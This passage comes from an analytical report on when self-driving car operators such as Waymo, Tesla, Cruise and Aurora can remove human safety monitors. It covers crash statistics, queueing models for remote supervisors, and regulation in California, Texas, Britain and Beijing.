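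Part of the reduction in injuries has nothing to do with driving, because nearly half the Waymo cars in these crashes were empty and there were fewer people to hurt. The roads also differ in ways the researchers couldn't correct for. Almost half of Waymo's crashes happened where the speed limit was 25 miles an hour or less, compared with 8% of the human drivers' crashes. Critics quoted in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) add that comparing a new car full of sensors with the average American car mostly shows the value of automatic emergency braking. That criticism matters more for deciding whether robotaxis are better than modern cars than for deciding whether Waymo was right to withdraw its monitors, since the alternative was the same car with a person in it.

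Koopman objects that such totals hide unusual failures and blocked streets. In December 2025, for example, Waymo recalled its software after its cars had repeatedly driven past stopped school buses. No child was hurt, so crash rates were unaffected, but a safety driver would have had several seconds to brake for a bus with flashing lights.

Monitors would now cost more than they saved if an injury crash costs $1 million on average. According to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026), Waymo claims its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. With an 82% reduction, that implies about 1,030 expected crashes and 185 actual ones, or one per 1.5 million miles. At $1 million each, the actual crashes cost 68 cents a mile. A monitor paid $2 a mile who prevented every one would still cost almost three times what they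 saved, and no monitor could prevent them all. In Teoh and colleagues' sample, the Waymo car could have been the main cause of only 10 of the 64 driverless crashes.

Deaths remain too rare for a firm conclusion. Waymo's 271 million miles are close to the 275 million death-free miles that RAND's formula requires, but they include fatal crashes. In January 2025, for example, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and one person died. Nobody blamed the Waymo, but a test that counts all deaths must include that one. Waymo has also changed its software many times over those miles.

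### Tesla from January 2026

Tesla's monitors in Austin sat in the front passenger seat. The company tested cars with nobody in front in December 2025 and began carrying passengers without a monitor on January 22, 2026. The head of Tesla's AI team, Ashok Elluswamy, said that only a few cars would run without monitors at first, while the rest of the fleet kept them, according to Geo News' *Elon Musk's Tesla robotaxi expanded to Austin without human safety drivers*.

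Observers soon noticed other Teslas driving behind the driverless ones. BGR's *Tesla's Robotaxis No Longer Have Safety Drivers In This US City* relays claims that the monitors had moved into these cars, though Tesla had not confirmed the cars' purpose. A following car costs more than a monitor in the passenger seat because it adds a vehicle. Its driver also has a worse view of the road ahead. It makes sense as a short transition or as a way to film the robotaxi from outside, but not as a permanent safeguard.

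Tesla ran driverless Model Ys in Dallas from April. By August, Austin's fleet also seemed to have no monitors left, though Bonk (2026), in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*, reported this only as likely. IT之家's *数据显示，特斯拉Robotaxi在奥斯汀或已实现完全无监督运行* (2026) attributes the claim to the founder of Robotaxi Tracker, a website that relies partly on sightings by the public. Tesla still had a monitor on board the Cybercab that hit a pothole in Austin that month, shortly before the model's first public rides. Putting monitors back for a new vehicle is sensible even if the software is the same, because the sensors, brakes and blind spots may differ.

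The fleet grew from 10 or 12 cars in June 2025 to 970 registered in Texas by late October 2026. In December, Kothari put it at more than 1,300 across all cities.

Tesla has announced driverless mileages several times. The last column of the table gives the strongest safety claim each mileage could support with 95% confidence if the cars had not crashed, based on the usual formula for event-free miles.

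| Announced | Driverless miles | Crash rate that a perfect record would rule out |
|---|---|---|
| July 22, 2026 | 380,000 | More than one per 127,000 miles |
| September 3, 2026 | 1 million | More than one per 334,000 miles |
| October 2026 | 3.1 million | More than one per 1.03 million miles |

*Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'* (Compton, 2026) reported that the July figure came with a claim of "zero notable incidents." Tesla estimates that average drivers have a minor collision every 229,000 miles. Even 380,000 miles with no collisions couldn't show that the robotaxis did as well, because that record would be compatible with a collision rate nearly twice that of average drivers. Showing it would have taken about 686,000 miles without a collision.

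Federal crash reporting has no "notable" category, and in July the federal file already held 22 Tesla robotaxi reports, about four of them apparently involving cars without a monitor on board. Six weeks later, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026) reported a million miles, which would have been enough to draw a conclusion only if the cars had had no crashes.

Tesla's October safety report, as described by Tesla Mag, lists no injuries, airbag deployments, or collisions with pedestrians or cyclists over 3.1 million miles. Tesla estimates that human drivers would have caused 9.1 injury collisions over the same distance. If its cars were as dangerous as human drivers, the probability of having none would be about one in 9,000. For airbag deployments, with 4.1 expected, the probability is about one in 60. For pedestrians and cyclists, Tesla expected only 0.52 collisions. Average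 human drivers would also have had none 59% of the time, so that result doesn't yet show whether Tesla's cars are safer.

Two features of the report weaken the stronger results. The injury count covers only collisions in which the robotaxi made the first contact, so it leaves out a crash in which another vehicle knocked an SUV into a stopped robotaxi and someone went to the hospital. That exclusion is reasonable for judging the software if the estimate for human drivers excludes the same kinds of crash. The larger problem is speed. UA.News' *Tesla Cybercab involved in eight US crashes in two months* (2026) gives a median speed before a crash of 1 mile an hour and a maximum of 29, across 43 reports. A fleet that stays on slow streets will injure few people even if it hits things often, so Tesla's estimate for human drivers has to come from equally slow streets. Evidence for particular conditions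 is also thin. The cars drove only 113,000 miles in rain, and even without a crash, that distance would be too short to rule out rates below one crash per 38,000 rainy miles.

A live counter on Tesla's safety page showed 3.64 million driverless miles on October 25, about 530,000 more than a week earlier. At that pace, the total would have reached about 6.5 million by early December, when Tesla announced 10 million autonomous miles. Either the fleet averaged more than twice that pace after October 25, or the 10 million includes miles driven with monitors on board.

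### Three comparisons that disagree about monitors

Comparing a company's crash rates before and after it withdrew monitors is not a reliable way to measure what the monitors achieved, because the published figures produce three incompatible results.

Waymo's monitored cars around Phoenix had one contact per 321,000 miles in 2019. From 2021 to 2024, its driverless cars had 372 contacts on public roads in about 50 million miles, by Teoh and colleagues' count, or one per 134,000. By this comparison, monitors prevented 58% of contacts. This appears to confirm the 59% that Waymo had calculated by counterfactual simulation.

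A comparison with human drivers suggests that withdrawing monitors had no effect on crash rates. An earlier IIHS study found that Google's test cars, which had monitors, crashed 64% less often than human drivers. The driverless Waymo cars crashed 68% less often.

Judging by crash rates, monitors appear to have been harmful at Tesla. The supervised cars in Austin crashed once every 36,000 miles through September 2025. By autumn 2026, the federal file held 43 Tesla robotaxi crash reports, about 24 of which seem to involve cars without a monitor. If the cars without monitors had driven between 2 and 3 million miles by then, they crashed once every 83,000 to 125,000 miles.

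None of these results isolates the monitors' effect, because the companies changed almost everything else as well. Waymo's driverless cars ran software with several more years of development, and their miles include San Francisco, where a car passes far more people and vehicles per mile than in a Phoenix suburb. Even among driverless cars, the contact rate fell from one per 50,000 miles in the first million miles to one per 134,000 in the longer record. That drop, which involved no monitors, is larger than the difference between the supervised and driverless records, and the agreement between 58% and 59% is a coincidence.

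Operators also choose where to withdraw monitors, which can make cars with monitors look less safe even when monitors prevent contacts. Suppose a car without a monitor has 5 contacts per million miles in the suburbs and 20 downtown, and monitors prevent 60% of them in both places. The operator withdraws monitors in the suburbs, where the car drives best, and keeps them downtown. Its records then show 5 contacts per million miles without monitors and 8 with them.

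Outsiders can't correct for any of this because companies publish too little. About 25 of Waymo's 89 police-reportable crashes happened with someone in the driving seat, but Waymo publishes only its driverless mileage, so outsiders can't calculate a crash rate for them. Teoh and colleagues recommend that regulators require mileage by month, location and type of operation, including whether a supervisor was in the car or remote. IIHS's president, David Harkey, has warned that current data aren't good enough to continuously monitor a large expansion.

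A company could settle the question by putting monitors in a random half of its cars, running the same software on the same streets, and comparing the two groups. If the true contact rates were those in the Waymo comparison, about 4.5 million miles in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Waymo now drives 9 million miles in less than three weeks, and the monitors would cost about $9 million. Injury crashes are much rarer, so detecting a halving of Waymo's injury rate would take about 70 million miles in each group and $140 million in wages. That expense is hard to justify when the monitors could save only 34 cents a mile.

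### Cruise's crash in October 2023

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi with nobody on board. The robotaxi braked, ran over her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car pulled over as it would after a minor crash, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles an hour.

A monitor would probably not have prevented the first impact, because the woman landed in front of the car just before it hit her. A cautious one might have slowed on seeing her in the next lane, which could have reduced her injuries. A monitor would have been more likely to prevent the dragging. The engineering firm Exponent, which reconstructed the crash for Cruise's lawyers, concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without checking. A monitor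 with a brake pedal would only have had to keep the car where it was. That requires understanding what has happened, not reacting quickly, and people are much better at it than at watching an empty road for hours.

Cruise had remote staff, but they had little chance of helping in time. *A Data-Informed Analysis of Scalable Supervision for Safety in Autonomous Vehicle Fleets* (Hickert, Yan and Wu, 2024) cites the company's claim that staff answered 98% of the cars' requests within three seconds. At these speeds, a car covers 20 feet in about that time. Staff would also have had to work out from camera images that someone was under the car, and the car did not wait for permission to move.

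California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later. The state considered the cars unsafe and accused the company of misrepresenting safety information, because officials said they had not initially learned about the dragging. Cruise halted its driverless service nationwide and returned to the road in 2024 with people behind the wheel. General Motors, which had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, stopped funding the robotaxis that December.

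The cost model's example, in which one crash in 20 would destroy the company, is therefore plausible. Teoh and colleagues count 41 driverless Cruise crashes worth reporting to the police, and one of them ended the business. Prompt disclosure might have saved it, so the crash alone doesn't explain the outcome. But a company can't count on handling its worst crash well, and the possibility of losing everything is a reason to keep monitors longer than wages and ordinary crash costs would suggest.

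### The observer in Aurora's trucks

Aurora, the company that took over Uber's self-driving unit, began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston without a driver at the end of April 2025. In mid-May it announced that a person would sit in the driver's seat again. Paccar, which built the trucks, had asked for this because the trucks contained prototype parts, not because of a crash. Aurora maintained that the observer wasn't necessary for safety and would not drive.

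Paccar's request makes sense because it could face lawsuits and bad publicity if a truck with its badge crashed, while Aurora would keep the wages it saved by leaving the seat empty. A supplier in that position will want a monitor for longer than the operator does.

The arrangement makes the record hard to interpret. Aurora continued to count these miles as driverless because its system was responsible for everything, including pulling over after a fault. Yet an observer in the driving seat who saw the truck heading for a stopped car would presumably brake, even if that was not part of the job. If so, a clean record again measures λ × p, the rate of failures that get past a person, instead of λ. By October 2025 the trucks had driven more than 100,000 miles with an observer, and Aurora reported no crash caused by its system. Even if the observers had no influence, that record would rule out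 only crash rates above one per 33,000 miles.

Aurora later announced that it would run trucks from another manufacturer, International, without an observer starting in the second quarter of 2026. Changing the supplier removes the objection, but because the trucks are different, Aurora has to gather some of the earlier evidence again.

### How many vehicles one remote supervisor can cover

Every company that removed its monitors kept staff who help the cars remotely. How many staff a company needs depends on how often its cars send requests for help and how long each request takes to handle. Hickert and colleagues cite a New York Times report that Cruise's staff intervened every 2.5 to 5 miles, which is once every 10 to 20 minutes at a city speed of 15 miles an hour. Cruise told CNBC in 2023 that its cars received help 2% to 4% of the time, and that it had about one assistant for every 15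 to 20 cars.

These figures are consistent with each other. If each car needs help for two minutes in every hour, one assistant who was never idle could serve 30 cars. But requests arrive at random, so a company needs spare staff to keep cars from waiting. With 300 cars, an average of 10 need help at any moment, and answering more than 99.9% of requests immediately takes 21 assistants, or one for every 14 cars. With 3,000 cars, it takes 128 assistants, or one for every 23. A larger fleet therefore needs fewer assistants per car, but each assistant can't serve more than 30 cars unless the cars need less help.

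The calculation uses a standard result from queueing theory, which Hickert and colleagues had applied in 2021 to a more dangerous task, merging onto a highway. Let L be the average number of merges that need a supervisor at the same moment, and k the number of supervisors. The share of merges that find everyone busy and go unsupervised is

(L^k / k!) / (1 + L + L²/2! + … + L^k/k!)

When L is 8, the results are:

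| Supervisors | Merges that go unsupervised |
|---|---|
| 10 | One in 8 |
| 15 | One in 110 |
| 20 | One in 6,300 |
| 25 | One in 1.2 million |

Eight supervisors would be enough for a region on average, but near-perfect coverage takes three times as many. Sharing supervisors between regions reduces the surplus. To leave fewer than one merge in a million uncovered, three such regions would need 75 supervisors if each had its own team, but 51 if they shared one.

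In both papers, a car requests a supervisor for a merge only if it and a vehicle on the highway could both reach the merge point within a few seconds. The farthest a vehicle can travel in h seconds is vh + ½ah², where v is its speed and a is its maximum acceleration. A vehicle going 60 miles an hour that can accelerate at 5 feet per second squared could cover about 500 feet in five seconds. If the nearest highway vehicle is farther than that from the merge point, the car merges without a supervisor.

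In the 2024 study, Hickert and colleagues tested remote supervision by simulating traffic at 1,097 merge points in three Californian counties, using data from August 1, 2018. They assumed that 25%, 50% or 75% of the vehicles were autonomous. With 25% in Los Angeles County, an average of eight merges needed a supervisor at once, and the peak was 32. Assigning one person to each autonomous car on the interstates would have required 5,067 people at the busiest moment. Remote supervision reduced the number of people needed by more than 99% in every case.

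The cars need even less help if they cooperate by sharing their planned movements and changing lanes to make room for one another. In Los Angeles, raising the share of cooperative cars from 25% to 75% increased the peak number of supervisors only from 25 to 38, so each one covered about 400 cars instead of 200. Average speed fell by at most 3% in any county. These results support the 2021 prediction that cooperation lets each supervisor cover more cars as adoption grows.

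The 99% saving comes from comparing two different jobs. A person in the car guards against any failure at any time, while the remote supervisors in the simulation deal only with merges. The study assumes that the cars handle everything else, such as staying in their lane. It also leaves out breaks and the time a supervisor needs to switch between cars. The five-second limit is based partly on a review in which more than 80% of average takeover times were shorter than that, but some people take longer than five seconds even when the average is shorter.

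The formula also assumes that requests are independent, which is least true in an emergency. In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco turned off traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo's cars could cross junctions without working lights on their own, but they sometimes sent requests to remote staff to confirm that it was safe. Waymo explained afterwards that so many requests arrived at once that responses were delayed, and some cars stopped in the street and added to the congestion. On-board monitors would not have had this backlog, because each would have handled only one car.

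Even an immediate answer helps only if the remote person can do something useful. The cars request help in the situations that are hardest for them to handle, and the remote person sees those situations only through cameras. Two of Tesla's crashes under remote control happened in gaps that would be awkward for a driver in the car. UA.News' *Five Tesla robotaxi crashes recorded during remote control* places one car between a concrete mixer and a parked SUV, and the other between a utility pole and a dumpster. Waymo's remote staff give advice that the car can reject, so they can't steer it into an obstacle or override it when it misinterprets the scene.

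Both arrangements depend on the car requesting help. A car that has misclassified a pedestrian as clutter sends no request, and the Cruise car sent none before it pulled over. Before removing its monitors, an operator could therefore review the takeovers that prevented a crash in the last supervised months and count how many followed a request from the car. Remote staff could replace the monitors in those cases at most, and the software would have to avoid the other crashes on its own.

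## How regulators and operators set the length of the supervised period

A company that wants to run driverless vehicles usually has to satisfy a government as well as its own engineers. Some governments set a minimum number of supervised test miles. Others issue permits in stages or require a safety case, the structured argument backed by evidence that Koopman recommends. A few laws and bills would require a person on board indefinitely. California combines a mileage minimum, a safety case and staged permits.

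### California's three permits

California has allowed road tests with a driver behind the wheel since September 2014, and rules that took effect in April 2018 let it issue permits for driverless tests, according to CalChamber Alert's *State OKs Driverless Testing, Public Use Rules for Autonomous Vehicles*. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) later decided to add a mileage minimum. The first draft of the new rules dates from April 25, 2025, according to California DMV's *Statement of Reasons for the Second Modified Regulatory Text* (2026), and the final rules followed on April 28, 2026, according to its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

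The final text kept the draft's 50,000 miles for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy trucks. California DMV's *Order to Adopt* the testing rules and its *Order to Adopt* the deployment rules set these minimums for driverless vehicles:

| Permit | Light vehicles | Heavy trucks |
|---|---|---|
| Testing with a driver | No minimum | No minimum |
| Testing without a driver | 50,000 miles with a driver | 500,000 miles with a driver |
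| Deployment | Another 50,000 miles, without a driver | Another 500,000 miles, without a driver |

Vehicles that can't exceed 25 miles an hour need only 10,000 miles at each stage. Truck companies can drive up to 400,000 of each stage's miles in other states if they give California the same reports on that driving. Light vehicles must complete all their miles in California, because the DMV considers places like San Francisco unusually complex.

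California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025), which accompanied the draft, bases the 50,000 miles on data from companies that had already obtained driverless permits, and the 500,000 miles on truck testing in other states and on trucks' longer routes and higher speeds. Neither number came from a calculation of acceptable risk. The department also wrote that it would judge each application as a whole rather than rely on the minimum alone.

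A tenfold difference between trucks and cars is still reasonable under the cost model. A monitor on a highway costs about a third as much per mile as one in city traffic, which makes the withdrawal threshold three times as strict. If the average truck crash also costs a little over three times as much as the average city crash, the threshold becomes ten times as strict.

Two other provisions affect when a company wants to withdraw its monitors. It must show that it can pay $5 million in damages, so a start-up can't ignore the cost of crashes because it has little money. It also can't charge passengers while it holds only a testing permit. Supervised rides therefore bring in data but no fares, which gives a taxi company a reason to finish testing quickly.

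### When monitors have to return

A driverless test permit covers only the conditions in the application. A company must apply again to use a new vehicle model or to drive in new areas, on new types of road, at different hours, in weather that the permit excluded, or at speeds more than 15 miles an hour higher. Before such a change, a light vehicle needs 25,000 more miles with a driver, and a heavy truck needs 250,000. Monitors therefore return for the new conditions, while the rest of the fleet can continue without them.

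The list doesn't include software updates. Companies give the DMV the version number when they apply, but the department describes it only as a marker in time, since versions change regularly. A company could therefore collect 50,000 miles with one version, then withdraw the monitors from vehicles running another version that has driven far less. In its safety case, the company should explain how it tests updates, but no rule requires a minimum distance for each version.

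The DMV can also order a company to put test drivers back in its cars for certain driving conditions. It can do this immediately if it finds an imminent hazard, and the company can have the restriction lifted by showing that it has fixed the problem. This is a useful alternative to suspending a permit. If cars have trouble only in heavy rain, for example, the DMV could require test drivers when it rains and let the cars run without them on dry days.

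### What replaced disengagement reports

Under the earlier rules, companies reported their miles, disengagements and collisions once a year, as Eno Center for Transportation's *California Prepares Driverless Testing Regulations for the Next Wave of AVs* describes. The 2025 draft still referred to disengagements in the summaries of truck tests in other states, according to Mondaq's *Californian Autonomous Vehicles Get a Revised Regulatory Load*. The final rules replace them with monthly reports, which become mandatory 120 days after the rules take effect:

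| Report | What companies must include |
|---|---|
| System failures | Every takeover by a test driver in response to a malfunction that keeps the system from driving reliably |
| Immobilizations | Every time a driverless car stops in a traffic lane and a person has to drive or retrieve it |
| Hard braking | Braking by the system at more than about half of g for at least half a second that cuts speed by about 7 mph or more |
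| Mileage | Miles driven by each vehicle, separately for tests with and without a driver |

The failure reports should be more informative than the old disengagement reports because they leave out precautionary takeovers. Companies must report a failure even if a simulation predicts it would have caused no harm, so they can't use a favorable simulation to hide failures. Because the reports don't have to include the simulated outcome, outsiders still can't tell how many of these failures would have ended in a crash.

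People can also disagree about what counts as a "malfunction". In Tempe, Uber's software discarded Herzberg's earlier positions each time it reclassified her, as its engineers had designed it to. If the operator had braked in time, Uber could have argued that nothing had malfunctioned. The DMV could reject that argument because the definition includes degraded performance, but it would first have to learn about the event. Failures that the monitor misses aren't reported, so the reports can't be used to calculate p.

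Hard braking depends less on the monitor's judgment, since the car's instruments measure it. But companies have to report it only on roads with speed limits of 35 miles an hour or more. Almost half of Waymo's driverless crashes in the insurance institute's study happened where the limit was 25 or less, and the reports will not include hard braking on those streets.

The new mileage reports partly meet Teoh and colleagues' request for better data. The DMV can now compare crashes per mile in tests with and without a driver, although the reports don't show where the cars drove.

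Police provide some evidence that doesn't come from the companies. Since July 2026 they have been able to issue a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, and the company must forward it to the DMV within 72 hours. Land Line's *California DMVs adopt new AV rules* describes an earlier case in San Bruno, where officers stopped a driverless car after an illegal U-turn but didn't issue a citation because there was no driver to cite.

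### What 50,000 miles can establish

If a car drives 50,000 miles without an autonomy failure, we can be 95% confident only that it fails less than once in about 17,000 miles. That rate is 24 times the threshold for withdrawing the monitor in the cost model's city example, which is one failure in 400,000 miles. At $1 million a crash, a car that failed once in 17,000 miles would cause about $60 in crash costs per mile without a monitor. It would also fail about three times in the 50,000 driverless miles that California requires before deployment.

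The rules don't require the miles to be free of failures, so a company with many failures can apply, and the DMV then has to decide whether they matter. If the department looked only at crashes, a crash-free record would be even weaker evidence. If monitors missed one failure in five, 50,000 miles without a crash would rule out only failure rates above one per 3,300 miles.

The table shows how well the minimum distinguishes cars of different quality, assuming that monitors catch and report every failure they can.

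| True failure rate | Average number of failures in 50,000 miles | Chance of no failures |
|---|---|---|
| One in 1,000 miles | 50 | Practically zero |
| One in 10,000 miles | 5 | 0.7% |
| One in 50,000 miles | 1 | 37% |
| One in 100,000 miles | 0.5 | 61% |
| One in 400,000 miles | 0.1 | 88% |

The minimum mileage is enough to identify a bad car. If a car fails 50 times over that distance, the DMV can be 95% confident that it fails between once in 760 miles and once in 1,350, which shows that it isn't ready. But the minimum is too short to reliably distinguish a car that fails once in 100,000 miles from one that fails once in 400,000, because both are likely to finish with a clean record. The higher minimum for trucks helps somewhat. Half a million miles without a failure rule out rates above one in 167,000 miles, but that limit is still well above the cost model's highway threshold of one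 in 1.2 million.

Particular conditions are tested even less. The miles must extend throughout the operational design domain, but the rules for light vehicles don't specify how many must be in each part of it. A company that drives 2% of its miles in fog will have 1,000 foggy miles. If no failures occur in those miles, the company can rule out only failure rates above one per 334 miles.

The minimum is also cheap to meet. Ten cars that each drive eight hours a day at 20 miles an hour can finish it in a month, and paying their monitors $2 a mile costs $100,000. The requirement will hardly affect an established developer such as Waymo, which drove 6.1 million supervised miles around Phoenix in 2019. It matters more to a new company that wants to save money or impress investors by withdrawing monitors within weeks.

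The minimum is useful for such companies because it makes them drive on the actual roads before they withdraw their monitors, and it gives the DMV a record to compare with the safety case. If a company predicted one failure in 100,000 miles and reports five in 50,000, its safety case is probably wrong. A month of supervised driving also shows whether the company can train monitors, keep records and report bad news. The minimum does harm only if a company or the public treats it as proof of safety.

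A better rule would tie the mileage to a result. The DMV could require, for instance, that the last 50,000 miles use the software intended for driverless operation, and that an outside reviewer check a sample of takeovers. This would stop companies from qualifying with an old version of the software or classifying serious failures as precautions, though it wouldn't prove that the car was safe.

### The safety case in California

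Because meeting the minimum shows so little, most of the evidence for withdrawing the monitor has to come from the safety case. California defines this as a "compelling, comprehensible, and valid case" that the system poses no unreasonable risk of death or injury. It covers the vehicle, the software, cybersecurity, testing, incident response and how the company manages safety. For driverless operation, the company must also describe its remote staff and give the average and maximum delay in the connection to them.

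California doesn't set a failure rate that a company's safety case has to establish. In its reasons for the draft rules, the DMV wrote that it would check the safety case for completeness when a company applied and refer to it again after incidents, and that this approach preserves self-certification. The final rules allow the DMV to consult outside experts but don't require it to. A complete safety case can still contain a weak argument, so its value depends heavily on how well the department's reviewers can challenge it.

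The requirement also applies to tests with a driver. This goes further than Arizona's policy before the Tempe crash, under which having an operator present was enough. But California's list of required topics doesn't include a plan for managing inattentive operators, which the NTSB had asked Arizona to require.

The final rules also require a permit for people who drive a car remotely, while remote assistants, who advise the car but don't drive it, need a driver's license and training. The draft would have required permits for both, according to Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Companies must explain how they decide the number of assistants they need, but the state doesn't set a ratio of assistants to cars.

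### Texas, Britain and Beijing

Ariel Wolf, a lawyer who specializes in autonomous vehicles, told FreightWaves for *Autonomous truck gold rush or California dreaming?* that at least 26 states take a different approach from California's. FreightWaves describes those states' rules as less prescriptive.

Companies have gone further in Texas than in most places, with less state supervision. A 2017 law allowed vehicles to operate without a driver or a special permit. Under a 2025 law, companies have needed state authorization for commercial driverless vehicles since May 2026. They must declare, among other things, that their vehicles can obey traffic laws and reach a safe stop if the system fails, and they must give emergency services a plan for dealing with the vehicles. The state can suspend an authorization if the vehicles endanger the public. Texas requires no minimum supervised mileage, so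 each company decides when to remove its monitors.

Texas's approach lets a company with strong evidence withdraw monitors without completing miles from which it would learn nothing. But a company can also withdraw them on weak evidence, and the state may not find out until something goes wrong. Texas relies on fear of lawsuits and bad publicity to discourage this, which works best for companies that have a lot to lose.

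Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a safety standard rather than a test distance. Its safety principles must aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers." This is stricter than matching the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. Before authorizing a vehicle, the government must be satisfied that it can drive safely and legally without anyone controlling or monitoring it. The government planned to apply the full act from the second half of 2027 and to allow pilots of driverless taxis and buses from spring 2026 under a separate permit scheme.

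A standard like this avoids the objection that a mileage minimum measures effort instead of safety. But somebody still has to show that a car meets it, and the statistical difficulties are the same in Britain as in California. Britain will have to decide how much evidence is enough, because the act doesn't set an amount.

Beijing moved monitors away from the controls in steps. In 2022, its pilot zone for automated driving allowed the developers Baidu and Pony.ai to carry passengers with a monitor in the front passenger seat. Later permits allowed the monitor to sit in the back seat and then to stay out of the car, and the companies received permission for fully driverless rides in March 2023.

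The first step removes most of the protection, because the monitor leaves the driving seat and can no longer steer or use the pedals normally. Someone in the back seat can reassure passengers or deal with a stuck car, but can do little about a pedestrian two seconds away. A regulator that uses such stages should therefore demand the strongest evidence before the first step. The later stages are more useful for testing remote support and passenger handling.

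### Laws that would keep a person on board

Until April 2026, California banned the testing and deployment of autonomous vehicles weighing 10,001 pounds or more. In 2023, its legislature passed a bill that would have required a trained person in heavy autonomous trucks even if the DMV lifted the ban. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill (Mishra, 2026), arguing that the DMV already had enough authority to keep the trucks safe. He vetoed a similar bill in 2024.

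The Teamsters, a union that represents truck drivers, supported those bills and strongly opposed the 2026 rules. In August it sued the DMV, CBS News reported in *Teamsters sue California DMV over driverless truck rules* (2026). The union accuses the department of failing to study the economic effects as the law requires and of giving too little weight to the danger to other road users, according to a TechCrunch report relayed by 铅笔如有神助 in *自动驾驶卡车获准在加州高速公路测试 两大公司率先获批* (2026). The case is in Alameda County Superior Court.

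Days after the lawsuit, Aurora and Kodiak received the first permits for heavy trucks, according to Popa (2026) in *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*. Lockridge (2026), in *Autonomous Truck Testing Moves Ahead in California as Teamsters Challenge Rules*, also reported that testing was going ahead while the union challenged the rules. Kodiak had already started testing a handful of trucks near its Mountain View office, according to Dnistran in *Self-Driving Trucks Are Already Hitting The Road In California*. These trucks still need a safety driver.

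A company with enough recent mileage in Texas might be able to remove that driver soon, because it could count 400,000 Texas miles and drive only 100,000 in California. Ten trucks averaging 60 miles an hour for eight hours a day would finish the California miles in three weeks, though the DMV would still have to approve the application. FreightWaves noted that California's 2026 election for governor might affect the rules but that a quick reversal would be difficult.

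Policy elsewhere in the United States is also unsettled. New York still required a licensed person in the driver's seat in early 2026, when Governor Kathy Hochul dropped a proposal to allow driverless taxis outside New York City. A bill introduced in Congress in 2025 would let highly automated trucks cross state lines with nobody on board.

The safety argument for keeping a person in an autonomous truck is strongest now, while the trucks' safety record is short. A loaded truck can weigh 80,000 pounds and needs a long distance to stop, so a failure can kill several people. The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association says autonomous trucks have not yet shown they can operate safely at scale, according to its magazine, Land Line. The association's members would compete with those trucks, but the public evidence supports the claim. For example, Aurora's first 100,000 miles with an observer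 were far too few to establish a low crash rate.

A requirement with no end date is harder to defend on safety grounds. In the cost model's highway example, a monitor costs 67 cents a mile and is worth that wage until the truck fails less than once every 1.2 million miles. If the truck improved to one failure every 12 million miles, the monitor would prevent only about 7 cents' worth of crashes per mile. The monitor's real value could be lower, because a person who has watched a truck drive perfectly for years may miss most of its failures. A legislature could avoid this problem by requiring a monitor only until trucks met a stated safety standard.

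Protecting jobs is a separate reason for such laws. The wage benefits a driver who would otherwise be unemployed. But if the aim is to protect drivers, a legislature should compare a permanent monitor with retraining, early pensions or a slower introduction of the trucks. A permanent monitor preserves a job that consists mostly of watching and removes much of a company's reason to automate, which opponents of driverless trucks may consider an advantage. Still, combining the safety and employment arguments makes it difficult to say what evidence should end the requirement, since crash records can't resolve a concern about employment.

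### Rules and guidance for safety drivers

Regulators have focused much more on how many miles a monitor must cover than on how well the monitor watches. California requires test drivers to know the system's limits and be able to take over immediately. It also sets standards for their driving records and training, but its rules are less demanding than the industry's own recommendations in several respects.

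| Subject | AVSC's recommendations | California's 2026 rules |
|---|---|---|
| Driving record | Employers check it | No more than one violation point, no at-fault injury crash, no drunk or drugged driving conviction in ten years |
| Drugs | Screening for all test drivers | Testing program for truck drivers |
| Training | Includes practice on a closed course | Includes defensive driving and recovery from hazardous situations |
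| Attention | Employers record whether drivers watch the road | Drivers must stay aware, but no camera requirement |
| Personal phones | Banned | No rule specific to test drivers |
| Rest | 15 minutes in every two hours | Commercial working-time rules for truck drivers only |
| Second person | Recommended during early tests | No requirement |

Federal working-time rules for interstate truck drivers allow up to 11 hours at the wheel, with a half-hour break after eight. Regulators wrote them for drivers rather than for people monitoring a self-driving truck. Google's employees often became careless within half an hour, so a truck monitor could be of little use long before reaching the legal limit.

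California requires companies to explain how they will prevent fatigue in remote drivers, but not in test drivers who sit in the car. Those test drivers can spend a whole shift waiting for one failure, which is at least as tiring as driving remotely. The DMV could extend the requirement to them by changing a few words.

One training rule requires companies to match instruction to both the monitor's experience and the system's maturity. This is especially useful because supervision becomes harder as failures become rarer. A company that takes the rule seriously would retrain experienced monitors as the car improves, even if they have never made a mistake.

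SAE International's J3018, the guidance on test drivers of Level 3 to 5 prototypes, also treats supervision as part of a larger test program. It covers how to choose and train drivers, manage their workload, plan routes and introduce new software into test cars. Koopman has urged states to make companies follow it. Both J3018 and the AVSC recommendations are voluntary unless a government or a contract requires them, and a company under pressure to save money can abandon a voluntary practice, as Uber did when it stopped using a second operator.

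Stricter supervision would probably prevent more harm during the supervised period than extra miles would. If a car fails once in 10,000 miles, a company that completes California's 50,000-mile minimum can expect five failures. If its monitors miss 28% of them, as Volvo's volunteers did, it can expect 1.4 crashes. Monitors who miss 5% would reduce that to 0.25. Doubling the minimum without improving the monitors would double the expected crashes in testing, although it would also provide more evidence about the car.

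### The criteria operators publish

A permit allows a company to withdraw its monitors but doesn't require it to. The more cautious companies have therefore developed their own criteria, which they publish in varying detail.

Waymo's readiness process, which it described in 2020, covers the vehicle and its sensors, the software's driving behavior, and operations such as remote support and maintenance. For each new set of driving conditions, managers review the results of hazard analysis, simulation, closed-course tests and supervised driving, then decide whether any unreasonable risk remains. They do not base this decision on any single test or mileage figure. In 2023 the company explained how it organizes this evidence into a safety case, and in 2025 it published 12 criteria for approving a release, including predicted collision risk and performance in collision-avoidance tests.

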